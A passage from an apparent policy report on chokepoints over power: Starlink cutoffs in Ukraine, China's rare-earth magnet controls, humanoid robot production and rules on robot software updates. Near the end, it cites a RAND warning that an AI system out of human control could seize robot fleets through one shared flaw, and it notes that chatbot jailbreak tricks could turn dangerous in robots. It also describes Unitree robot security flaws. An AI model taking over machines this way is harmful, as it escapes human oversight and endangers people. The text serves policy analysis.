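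Russian units lost their connections within days, as did some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time. In the middle of the month, Ukrainian forces retook about 200 square kilometers in five days, according to an AFP analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute thought the counterattacks probably took advantage of the Starlink block. But Russia was restricting Telegram, an app its soldiers also relied on, around the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

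The approved list works somewhat like a joint veto, since a terminal operates in Ukraine only if the government registers it and SpaceX serves it. The list protects Ukraine against Russian users but not against SpaceX, which can still switch off a registered terminal on its own. It also gives the Ukrainian government new power over its citizens, because private users must register too. A government that wanted to silence its opponents could remove them from such a list.

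### What the owner of a network can stop

A parts supplier affects future drone production, while the owner of a communications network can disable equipment that soldiers are already using, within minutes and without sending anyone to the front. The Starlink cases show that this can be done by area, by speed or by individual terminal. A selective cut may also be hard to recognize, because soldiers who lose their connection cannot easily tell whether the cause is an order, jamming or a fault.

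A fault can be just as serious. On July 24, 2025, a software failure took Starlink down around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front.

Most FPV drones use their own radio links or fiber, so they could still fly without Starlink. Losing it would mainly affect the commanders who watch the drones' video, the units that coordinate with them, and the drones that fly too far for an ordinary radio. Substitutes are scarce. The European operator Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine in April 2025, about one for every 50 Starlink terminals.

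Manufacturers can keep some control over drones they have sold, too. DJI's drones broadcast data that let a device called AeroScope locate the pilot, so Russian forces could use it to find Ukrainian operators. DJI said nobody could turn the feature off, but Ukrainian programmers did so by changing the drones' built-in software. By one account, they modified it 40 times in two years. Users can often get around a manufacturer's controls on a drone they physically hold, but they have no such access to SpaceX's satellites.

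AI may reduce this dependence. Tollast describes drones with small onboard computers that can navigate without satellite signals and stay locked on a target after losing contact with the pilot. These were still a small share of the drones in use in late 2025. They need a better chip but no network for the last part of the flight, so some control moves from the network's owner to the chip's supplier.

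### Cheap drones for states and criminals

Ukraine partly fits Orwell's argument, which covered national independence as well as revolutions. Ukraine has far fewer people and less money than Russia, yet it has fought Russia to a near standstill, in part with weapons that small workshops can assemble. But unlike musket makers, these workshops depend on imported parts and a foreign satellite network. Ukraine is also a state with taxes, conscripts and foreign aid, so its success doesn't show what ordinary people could do against their own government.

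Large states can buy cheap weapons in greater numbers than anyone else. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in January 2026 that the two armies used about the same number of drones at the front, but that Ukraine was still catching up in fiber-optic ones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Russia had adopted those on a large scale in 2024, which surprised Ukraine. Ukraine, the weaker side, thought of many of the early uses of drones, and Russia copied them.

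Each side also keeps finding ways to counter the other's drones, some of them cheap. Ukraine's Sting interceptor costs about $2,500 and can destroy some attack drones that would otherwise require a Patriot missile costing more than $3 million, according to the website Just Security. Such interceptors help a poor country defend its cities, but they would equally help a government defend itself against rebels with drones.

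Cheap drones have also attracted criminal and terrorist groups. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters on Iraqi troops in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. The Mexican army counted more than 200 attacks with bomb-dropping drones in the first eight months of 2023, many of them by drug cartels. Such groups don't need millions of drones and can buy consumer models in a shop, so a factory embargo would hardly affect them.

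A would-be ruler could buy 10,000 drones at $500 each for $5 million, so price does little to keep drones from rich or well-connected people. The need for pilots limits them more at present. An FPV drone needs a trained person to fly it into its target, and that person can refuse to fly it into a crowd. Onboard computers that let a drone finish its attack without a radio link also reduce the training and attention it needs from a pilot. If these computers eventually choose the targets too, a pilot's refusal will no longer prevent an attack.

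## China's export controls on rare-earth magnets

The motors in Ukraine's drones, like those in most robots, cars and missiles, depend on magnets that come mostly from China. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2010 and again in 2025, each time during a dispute with another government. These episodes give some idea of what a country can gain from controlling a chokepoint and how long the advantage lasts.

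### What the magnets do

A typical small electric motor has permanent magnets on the part that spins and coils of wire on the part that stays still. Electronics send current through each set of coils in turn, creating a moving magnetic field that the magnets follow. Stronger magnets give more turning force for the same current and weight.

The strongest magnets in wide use contain neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. Small amounts of two others, dysprosium and terbium, keep the magnets strong when they get hot. Magnets made of ferrite, a cheap ceramic without rare earths, are only about a tenth as strong, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *Rare Earth Elements*.

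Small, light motors matter most in machines that fly or walk. A drone has to lift its own motors, a robot's arm has to carry the motors in its elbow and wrist, and a missile has little room for its fin motors. Cars can use heavier motors, but most electric cars use 2 to 4 kilograms of rare-earth magnets to drive the wheels. Gasoline cars contain a few hundred grams in small motors, sensors and speakers, so a magnet shortage can stop their production too.

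### From ore to magnet

China's share of production rises from the mine to the finished magnet. The IEA gives these figures for 2024, and those for mining and separation cover the four main magnet metals.

| Step | What happens | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Workers dig and crush ore, or wash the metals out of clay | 60% |
| Separation | Chemical plants split the mixture into pure oxides, in dozens to hundreds of stages | 91% |
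| Metal-making | Furnaces turn the oxides into metal, usually in molten salt | No comparable figure; few plants elsewhere |
| Magnet-making | Factories mill the alloy to powder, press it, bake it and magnetize it | 94% |

The last figure is for *sintered* magnets, which are baked from powder and used in car motors. China makes about 80 percent of the weaker magnets that factories mold from powder and plastic. Its share of rare-earth separation has fallen since 2024. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts it at 85 percent in 2025, after new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia.

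Magnet-making is the most concentrated step. Japan has about 5 percent of it, and all other countries share the remaining 1 percent. Even if one country had all of that 1 percent, the concentration index would be

94² + 5² + 1² = 8,862

which is equivalent to 1.13 equal-sized suppliers. In 2005 China and Japan each made about half of the world's sintered magnets, and the index was a little under 5,000.

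Many Chinese companies make the magnets, but they count as one supplier here because they all need their government's permission to export the controlled types. Two state-owned groups have held all of China's rare-earth mining quotas since February 2024, and producers have had to log every shipment of rare earths in a national database since 2025.

### The controls of April and October 2025

President Trump announced broad tariffs on April 2, 2025. Two days later, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. The rule applied to buyers in every country. Officials had to approve each license individually, and China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier.

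Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan. Yet China exported 57,392 metric tons of magnets in all of 2025, only 1.3 percent less than in 2024, according to S&P Global. A gap of about two months was enough to stop factories because manufacturers keep small stocks.

The United States and China had agreed in Geneva in mid-May to cut most of their new tariffs for 90 days. American officials then complained that the magnets were still not arriving, and the United States restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. In June the two sides reached a deal in London. China promised to speed up the export licenses, and the United States lifted its restrictions by early July.

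On October 9 China announced much wider rules, ten days after Washington had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. It added processing equipment and five more rare earths to the list, including holmium, which magnet makers had begun using in place of the metals restricted in April. From December, companies abroad would also have needed a Chinese license to sell foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of them. Baskaran (2025) noted in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that the rules strengthened China's position before a planned meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping.

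The IEA estimates that the October rules, if fully enforced, would have put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, about a thousand times the $6.4 billion a year that the rare earths themselves sell for. The IEA assumes that China grants no licenses, and it counts the full price of every car, laptop and aircraft with a magnet in it. The estimate is therefore best read as an upper limit on direct losses, though the IEA expects further losses in services that depend on these products.

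Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff in reply, but he and Xi reached a truce in South Korea on October 30. China suspended the October rules for a year and agreed to buy American soybeans. The United States halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl and suspended its new rule on subsidiaries, also for a year.

Both sides made concessions, but China seems to have done slightly better. It gave up rules that were three weeks old and had mostly not taken effect, and it kept the April licenses, which had stopped the factories. In exchange, it got a lower tariff and relief from an export restriction that Washington had justified on national security grounds. The United States kept most of its other tariffs.

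### The position at the end of 2026

The truce still holds. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by only two months, to January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month but reached no new agreement on rare earths (EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026)). The April licenses remain in force (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)).

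China also restricts magnet exports to some countries more than others. Its exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but it held back supplies to the United States and imposed new restrictions on Japan (Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026)). The restrictions on Japan began in January, after Japan's prime minister angered Beijing with remarks about Taiwan. In August 2026, China sent the United States 512 metric tons of magnets, 13 percent less than a year earlier (MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026)).

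China's export controls are strictest for military buyers. In November 2026 China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept a separate ban on exporting goods with both civil and military uses to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A supplier can therefore try to refuse an army while still selling to civilian buyers in the same country, although it can't easily trace a magnet after a civilian firm buys it.

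### The 2010 dispute with Japan

In September 2010 the Japanese coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with its ships near islands both countries claim. Traders soon reported that rare-earth shipments from China to Japan had stopped. Japan released the captain within weeks. China denied imposing an embargo, and scholars still disagree about how complete it was and whether it influenced Japan's decision. China had already cut its rare-earth export quotas for all countries that summer.

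Some rare-earth prices rose as much as tenfold, then fell after 2011 as buyers used less and new mines opened. The World Trade Organization ruled against China's export quotas in 2014, and China dropped them the next year.

The high prices financed new mines, but not all of them lasted. Japan put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company that opened a separation plant in Malaysia in 2012 and is still one of the largest producers outside China. The American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California but went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. MP Materials later restarted the mine. The United States mined no rare earths in 2010 and an estimated 51,000 tons in 2025, measured as oxides, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026).

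China mined about 97 percent of the world's rare earths in 2010 and 60 percent of those used in magnets in 2024, a large drop even though the second figure covers only the magnet metals. Japan still bought roughly 60 percent of its rare earths from China a decade after the dispute, down from about 90 percent before it. Japan also redesigned motors to use less of these metals, and its total demand for rare earths is now nearly 30 percent below the 2010 level.

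But Japan's own share of magnet-making fell from nearly half in 2005 to about 5 percent in 2024. Using a chokepoint does encourage other countries to replace it, but in this case they replaced much of China's ore, the easiest part to replace, while China took over the manufacturing. The controls of 2025 could therefore do far more damage than those of 2010.

### How soon other supplies could replace China's

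Governments have spent more since April 2025 than they did after 2010. The American government has bought 15 percent of MP Materials, according to Industrial Info, and has lent $620 million to Vulcan Elements, which plans a magnet factory in North Carolina. Rich countries' commitments to critical minerals of all kinds reached about $65 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure, though the countries have paid out much less, according to the IEA. China's restrictions also make it easier for new competitors to earn a profit, because dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China in 2026.

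New magnet factories opened in the United States and Estonia in 2025, but plants outside China still meet only about 14 percent of demand there. The IEA expects current and announced projects there to produce about 57,000 metric tons of magnets in 2035, roughly as much as China exported in 2025. Those magnets would contain 18,000 tons of rare earths, while demand outside China for all uses of the magnet metals would be about 60,000 tons. China's share of rare-earth separation will fall to 70 percent by 2035 if the planned separation plants open on time.

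The time needed to get equipment and train people to use it is a bigger obstacle to building a full supply chain outside China than money. The supply chain would cost about $60 billion over ten years, and a tripling of rare-earth prices would add only 0.1 percent to the price of a car. New mines take about eight years on average to develop. Only one company outside China sells the machines for an important step that makes magnets more heat-resistant, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. China has also restricted exports of its magnet-making technology since December 2023.

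Recycling will not help much before the 2040s. Most recycled material today is scrap from magnet factories, nearly all of which are in China. Old electric-car motors outside China could yield 4,000 tons of rare earths a year by 2040 and 12,000 tons by 2050.

Motors without rare earths are already practical where weight matters less. Some electric cars use motors that create all their magnetism with electric current, and ferrite magnets work well enough in many household appliances. Replacing rare earths is harder in drones and robots. Niron Magnetics is building a factory in Minnesota to make iron nitride magnets, which could in theory approach the strength of neodymium ones, but the IEA places the technology between the laboratory and pilot production. Neodymium magnets with little or no dysprosium or terbium, which are added for heat resistance, are closer to wide use. They would weaken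 the April controls, which cover those additives but not neodymium.

Stockpiles would work sooner than any of these. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could together stockpile a year's worth of the at-risk imports at a net cost of around $200 million. With such a stockpile, a cutoff like the one in spring 2025 would hardly affect factories. A longer embargo would still hurt, but governments would have a year to negotiate or find other supplies.

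China's advantage will therefore probably last into the 2030s, though each new plant and stockpile outside China will weaken it. The new plants will spread power among more countries, but having more sellers will also make an embargo harder to maintain, as it has with nuclear equipment.

### Refusing supply to stop a seizure of power

No government appears to have withheld rare earths to prevent a coup or remove a ruler who had taken power illegally. China used its controls to get lower tariffs, loosen American export restrictions and pressure Japan. In Myanmar it has even used its position as a buyer to help a military regime. Myanmar mined more than 40 percent of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, much of it in territory that rebels took that year from the generals behind the 2021 coup. Reuters reported in July 2025 that China had threatened to stop buying the rebels' minerals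 unless they stopped trying to capture the town of Bhamo from the army.

Arms embargoes are the closest precedent for denying supplies to people who hold power illegitimately. The best example is Haiti, where the army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on weapons and oil in June 1993, which brought the generals to negotiate, and within weeks the army's commander signed an agreement to let Aristide return. The Council suspended the embargo, and the army broke the agreement. The Council then restored the embargo, but smugglers brought fuel across the Dominican border. It took the threat of an invasion to remove the generals, who left only after American troops landed in September 1994.

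Other embargoes have had less effect on the rulers they were aimed at. The United States withheld fighter jets from Egypt after the military takeover of 2013, then released them in 2015 while the same rulers were still in power. After Myanmar's coup, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling on states to stop sending arms to the country. By 2023 a UN investigator had found that at least $1 billion in weapons and military supplies had reached the army, mostly from Russia and China. South Africa responded to the mandatory embargo of 1977 by building an arms industry that was soon exporting artillery.

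Keeping magnets from plotters would be harder than keeping fighter jets from them, because plotters would need only a small quantity of magnets. If each of a small drone's four motors contains 10 grams of magnets, 10,000 drones need 400 kilograms, about as much as 100 to 200 electric cars contain. Even the 7 million drones that Ukraine planned for 2026 would need only 280 metric tons, or half a percent of China's magnet exports in 2025. Middlemen can easily hide quantities like these in ordinary trade.

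Robots need more magnet material. If a humanoid robot takes 3 kilograms of magnets, about as much as an electric car, a police force of 100,000 robots would need 300 metric tons, less than China shipped to the United States in August 2026. A company building 10 million robots would need 30,000 tons, more than half of China's yearly exports, and could hardly hide its orders. Magnet controls could therefore slow a build-up on that scale if the company was outside China and the Chinese government wanted to stop it.

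## Robot fleets

Ten million humanoid robots would be about 600 times the world's 2025 production. Most robots today are much simpler than humanoids. The best estimates of yearly production come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
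| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection and surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Filming, farming and war |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Vacuuming floors |

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China. The United States came second with about 38,500, followed by Japan, South Korea and Germany. The concentration index for installations by country is about 3,600. China's factories already had about 2 million robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan's, according to IFR's *China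 Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

Most industrial robots are arms fixed in place, so their owner could not send them to surround a parliament. They matter because they can help make machines that move. The IFR reports that businesses bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for moving goods.

### Who makes the humanoids

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robots. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms. It also cites a Chinese industry alliance, which claims more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that a third firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000. Even the lowest of these figures is higher than the estimate for all of 2025. Forecasts for all of 2026 range from 50,000 to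 60,000.

The market shares below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). All five companies are Chinese.

| Maker | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 | 43% |
| Unitree | More than 7,000 | 31% |
| Galbot | More than 1,100 | 5% |
| UBTECH | About 1,000 | 4.4% |
| Leju | 650 | 2.9% |
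| All others | About 3,000 | 14% |

The concentration index for the five is

43² + 31² + 5² + 4.4² + 2.9² ≈ 2,860

and the smaller makers add at most about 40 points. The total of roughly 2,900 is equivalent to about 3.4 equal-sized suppliers. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

The index is much higher when calculated by country. Chinese companies shipped more than 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). This gives an index of at least 9,400, which is higher than for magnet-making. Tesla, the best-known American maker, had nearly 5 percent of installations in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), but was not among the top five in early 2026.

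Chinese companies are also strong in robot dogs, which are more common than humanoids in security work. Denain and Rivière put Unitree's share of that market at about 40 percent, and its cheapest models cost around $1,600. AgiBot's spin-off AgiQuad and Deep Robotics, both also Chinese, led in heavier industrial models in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half* (2026).

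### The scarce parts

The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are its *reducers*. A reducer is a set of precision gears that converts an electric motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them.

Denain and Rivière worked out how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply. Their basic design uses six planetary reducers, in joints that bear weight, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit annual production to about 500,000 humanoids. That is 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but it assumes that factory arms and other machines get no reducers.

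The next limits are well above that. The supply of sensors that measure a joint's force and position would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, would be enough for 1.5 million. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. More dexterous hands would lower the limits, because designs like the current version of Tesla's Optimus robot, which has about 50 actuators in each hand, could triple the demand for reducers.

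Reducers would make a poor long-term chokepoint. Making them requires precise machine tools but no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Much of the new capacity is in China, where low-cost manufacturers are taking business from Japanese companies.

China could therefore deny other countries both robots and many of the parts needed to make them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China's control of raw materials, magnets and batteries is already enough to severely restrict American production of robots and other AI devices. The paper also notes that China needs foreign customers, which gives those countries some leverage. But foreign suppliers could do little to stop someone from using robots to seize power inside China.

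### Robots in policing, guarding and war

Police have used remote-controlled robots for decades, mainly to handle bombs. In July 2016, Dallas police attached an explosive to one and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

Patrol robots have done much less. In September 2023 New York's police began testing a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station. It recorded video, could not climb stairs and usually had an officer beside it. The city withdrew it within months. In late 2024 the US Secret Service used a robot dog with cameras to patrol the grounds of Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's home in Florida. In November 2025 UBTECH won a contract worth about $37 million to supply humanoid robots for border crossings in southern China, where their planned jobs included guiding travelers and helping with patrols.

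Ukraine has gone furthest in using ground robots in combat. In December 2024, one of its brigades attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. In July 2025, another brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. Later that year, a Ukrainian unit said that a tracked robot with a machine gun had held a position for about 45 days while a crew serviced it every two days. Most of Ukraine's ground robots carry supplies or wounded soldiers, and people steer them from a distance.

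Humanoids have played almost no part in fighting so far. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 60 percent of those shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment, research or producing training data for other robots. About 19 percent worked as guides or in other services, 13 percent in manufacturing and 5 percent in warehouses. For example, AgiBot's robots inspect tablet computers on a production line in Nanchang, and 100 others guide shoppers in ASDA stores, according to Gasgoo.

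A regime could use today's robots to watch a square, deliver ammunition or shoot at a crowd. It would still need people to steer, reload and repair them, and to search houses and arrest anyone who resisted. Those people can refuse, as drone pilots can. Better AI would first remove the need for people to steer the robots, since AI can improve without any change to the hardware.

### Making, owning and updating robots

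A robot's makers, its owners and those who can change its software can each control it. The table compares what each group can stop.

| Kind of control | Who has it today | What it can stop | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making robots and parts | Mostly companies in China | New robots and spare parts | Months to years |
| Owning robots | Factories, shops, universities, police and armies | The use of the owner's own robots | At once, if the robots obey |
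| Updating or disabling robots | Usually the maker, and sometimes a hacker | Any connected robot with the same software | Minutes to days |

Ownership is already more spread out than manufacturing. IDC attributes 77.9 percent of humanoid shipments in early 2026 to China. This seems to be the share sold there rather than made there, which would mean that buyers elsewhere got more than 5,000 robots in six months. But wider ownership does little to spread control if the maker can update the robots remotely.

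Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organization RAND, warn that a single software update could put millions of robots, including drones and self-driving cars, under the control of an enemy equipped with AI. A hostile state, or an AI system out of human control, could use one flaw shared by many machines to take them over together. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that can move freely, handle objects well and run a powerful AI model on their own computers. These are also the most useful robots, so restricting them would be expensive.

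The warning is about a possible future, and today's robots are too few and too clumsy for the worst scenarios. RAND also thinks companies could deal with much of the risk by following ordinary good practice in computer security. Researchers who examined Unitree's robots in 2025 found that the company had not done so.

In the spring, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dogs came with a remote-access service that the company had not told buyers about. Anyone with the right key could find connected dogs and control them over the internet. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the key, and it shut the service down.

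In September the same researchers published a flaw in the Bluetooth system that owners use to connect newer Unitree robots, both robot dogs and humanoids, to Wi-Fi. The robots used the same built-in secret keys, so an attacker within range could gain full control of one, which could then attack others nearby on its own. Unitree said later that month that it had fixed most of the problems. The security company Alias Robotics also found that Unitree's G1 humanoid regularly sent data about itself to servers in China without telling its owner.

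No attacker is known to have used these flaws to take over a large fleet, but an attack using the Bluetooth flaw could have spread from robot to robot, even between robots with different owners. Attackers may also be able to mislead a robot's AI model. Goemans and colleagues warn that the tricks people use to make chatbots ignore their safety training could become physically dangerous once such models control robots. They think managing this risk will require several companies in the supply chain to cooperate, since the model's developer, the robot's maker and the owner each control only part of the system.

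### Musk's "robot army"

On a call with Tesla's investors on October 22, 2025, Elon Musk said he wanted a larger share of the company's votes because he did not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without a "strong influence" over it. He said he did not want complete control, and that shareholders should still be able to dismiss him if he went insane.

Two weeks later, more than 75 percent of the votes cast by shareholders supported a pay plan that could raise his stake to about 25 percent. One of the plan's targets is the delivery of a million robots.

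Musk often exaggerates, and by "army" he probably meant a large workforce. But influence over Tesla could mean influence over robots it has already sold. Tesla updates the software in its customers' cars over the internet, and could do the same with robots. A million owners would then depend on one company's decisions, much as Ukrainian soldiers depend on SpaceX for Starlink.

Tesla's shareholders and directors are a check on Musk, but their job is to protect the company's value. They have no duty to protect a country's constitution, and most citizens who might face the robots have no vote at Tesla.

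### How long robots will stay scarce

A police force of 100,000 robots, enough for a country of 50 million, would need more humanoids than the world is expected to produce in 2026. For now, the scarcity of humanoids and their limited abilities both make it hard to replace police officers with them.

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Demand for robots would be almost unlimited, but companies would need new factories to build them. A factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and usually 10 to 12. In most Western countries, it takes more than two years, though converting a car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Companies would therefore spend much of 2028 building capacity.

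On that timetable, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At the lower range, the police force of 100,000 would need only 3 to 7 percent of one year's output.

This forecast is based partly on earlier emergencies. During the Second World War, growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber was slower, taking four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with government money. These cases may understate how fast robot production could grow, since the profits could be far larger, or overstate it, since governments at war can order whole industries to switch products.

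The forecast assumes that ordinary people run the factories and that robots do little of the work. Growth could be much faster only if both assumptions were false.

### The industrial explosion

Researchers at Forethought call this faster growth the *industrial explosion*. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases.

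In the first phase, AI designs the factories, plans the work and tells each human worker what to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that an AI system could watch through an unskilled worker's phone and say which part goes where. Meanwhile, he said, the AI's owners could buy car factories and convert them to make robots. Hadshar and Davidson's essay *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

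In the second phase, robots do the physical work too. They mine the ore, make the parts and build more factories, which make more robots, so growth no longer depends on the number of human workers. According to the essay, such an economy could double in an estimated one year or so with today's physical technology.

The third phase would use far smaller machines that build things by placing atoms precisely. Small machines can work faster because they move shorter distances. Nobody has built a general-purpose factory of this kind, so the phase is highly speculative. Supporters of the idea cite living things as evidence that fast copying is possible. Kokotajlo cites grass, which he says doubles every few weeks, and algae, which doubles in hours.

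Even the second phase would quickly produce enormous numbers. If a fleet starts with 100,000 robots and doubles every *d* years, its size after *t* years is

100,000 × 2^(*t*/*d*)

A fleet of 100,000 humanoid robots would grow to about 102 million after ten doublings. This would take ten years if the fleet doubled every year, or five if it doubled every six months. The starting figure is realistic, because Counterpoint Research expects the total number of humanoids installed to pass 100,000 by 2027, according to Robotics and Automation News.

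Small differences in growth rates also have large effects on the balance of power. Suppose two countries each start with 100,000 robots, and one fleet doubles every six months while the other doubles every year. After five years the first country has 102 million robots and the second has 3.2 million, a ratio of 32 to 1. An industrial explosion would therefore tend to concentrate power with whoever grew fastest, even if everyone started with equal fleets and the same free AI models.

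### Mines, permits and repairs

Critics of these forecasts doubt that the supply of materials can keep doubling. In the tenth year of annual doubling, factories would have to make 51 million robots. Built to Denain and Rivière's basic design, these robots would need about 307 million planetary reducers, roughly 100 times what the world makes now. At 3 kilograms of magnets per robot, they would need almost three times the weight of magnets that China exported in 2025. New mines are slow to open.

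Lithium for the batteries is another concern. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) suggests that demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year. In the online discussion of the piece, its author passed on a reader's estimate that making that many would take ten times the world's current lithium production. At that rate, 51 million robots would take about half of current production. Lithium is therefore a serious obstacle to making a billion robots a year, but probably not to making the first 100 million.

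Permits and construction could slow growth more than geology does. Factories, mines and power lines need approval, and people nearby can object or sue. Supporters of the forecast reply that governments waive such rules when they feel threatened, as they did in wartime. Davidson and MacAskill think authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in this phase, likely in part because they can override objections more easily. If so, permits would slow open societies most, leaving the most robots in the countries with the fewest checks on their rulers.

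Robots also break down. One reader in the same discussion compared them with cars. A car that ran 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, about 22 times what an average American drives, and repairs might cost more than twice as much as the car. In reply to an earlier comment, the author had said that robot repair shops would become as common as garages, and had already assumed that robots would last only three years.

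Breakdowns would make a robot fleet considerably more expensive, but they would do less to slow its growth. If production doubles every year and robots last three years, factories now make eight times as many robots as they did when the ones wearing out were built, so replacements take up only an eighth of production. Repairs matter more as a check on power, because as long as people do them, a ruler with a million robots depends on thousands of technicians, who could go on strike.

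The evidence for fast growth in the first phase is stronger than the evidence for ten steady doublings. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and for customers who mostly don't use the robots for productive work. Factory arms have taken eight years to double. It seems reasonable to expect humanoids to be scarce until the end of the 2020s, but unwise to count on that scarcity for much longer.

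### Rules on ownership, registration and updates

The most direct rule would limit how many robots one person or company may own, but it would be easy to evade. An owner could divide the robots among several companies, and the manufacturer could still control all of them through software updates. Dividing ownership would not get around a limit on the total number of robots, like the permits proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A*, but the manufacturer could still control the robots that were allowed.

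Registration would help officials and the public notice a build-up. It could work much like car registration, recording each robot's owner, location and software supplier. The software supplier would be the most useful entry, because it would show whether 50 owners had bought robots that one company could command. But a government that wanted to disarm its opponents could use the register to find their robots. Several independent bodies, including courts and the legislature, would need access to it.

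Rules on updates matter most, because they apply to robots already in use. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND suggest letting robots receive updates only while standing still and plugged in at an authorized station. They also suggest encrypted channels for human controllers, beacons that announce a robot's location and status, and wireless commands that make it shut down safely. These measures would make the robots harder to hack, but they could also give great power to whoever decides which stations and controllers count as authorized. Vermeer and colleagues don't say how to divide that power, as they were concerned mainly with criminals, hostile states and out-of-control AI systems.

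One way to divide control over a fleet's software updates is a joint veto. A robot would install an update only if the maker had signed it, an independent inspector had approved it and the owner had agreed. A government could also limit the speed of updates. If a maker could update no more than 5 percent of its robots a day, a hostile update that someone noticed after two days would have reached at most 10 percent of them. However, an urgent security fix would take 20 days to reach every robot. The limit also wouldn't stop a hidden instruction that did nothing until the whole fleet had it, so inspectors would still have to examine the software.

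Existing and proposed laws cover parts of this. Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027 they must also provide security updates and let users opt out of automatic ones. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese and Russian software in the communication and self-driving systems of new cars, starting with the 2027 model year. In March 2026, American lawmakers from both parties introduced the American Security Robotics Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using ground robots, including humanoids, from China and other countries the US considers adversaries.

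The two American measures address control by a foreign maker. They would not stop an American company or president from misusing American robots, and they could make the domestic market more concentrated. If American buyers had to avoid the companies that make 97 percent of the world's humanoids, they would have very few suppliers left and would find it difficult to buy from several, as Forethought recommends for armies.

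Legal limits on updates would also be much less effective once someone had taken over the government that enforced them. A switch on the robot that physically disconnects its battery would still work if the owner could get close enough to use it.

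## Advanced chips and the factories that make them

Robots need chips to run AI models, and the data centers that could run a whole AI workforce need hundreds of thousands of chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and a handful of American companies own most of those already in use. The companies that could stop production of new chips are therefore not the ones that could switch off most existing chips.

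### From design to data center

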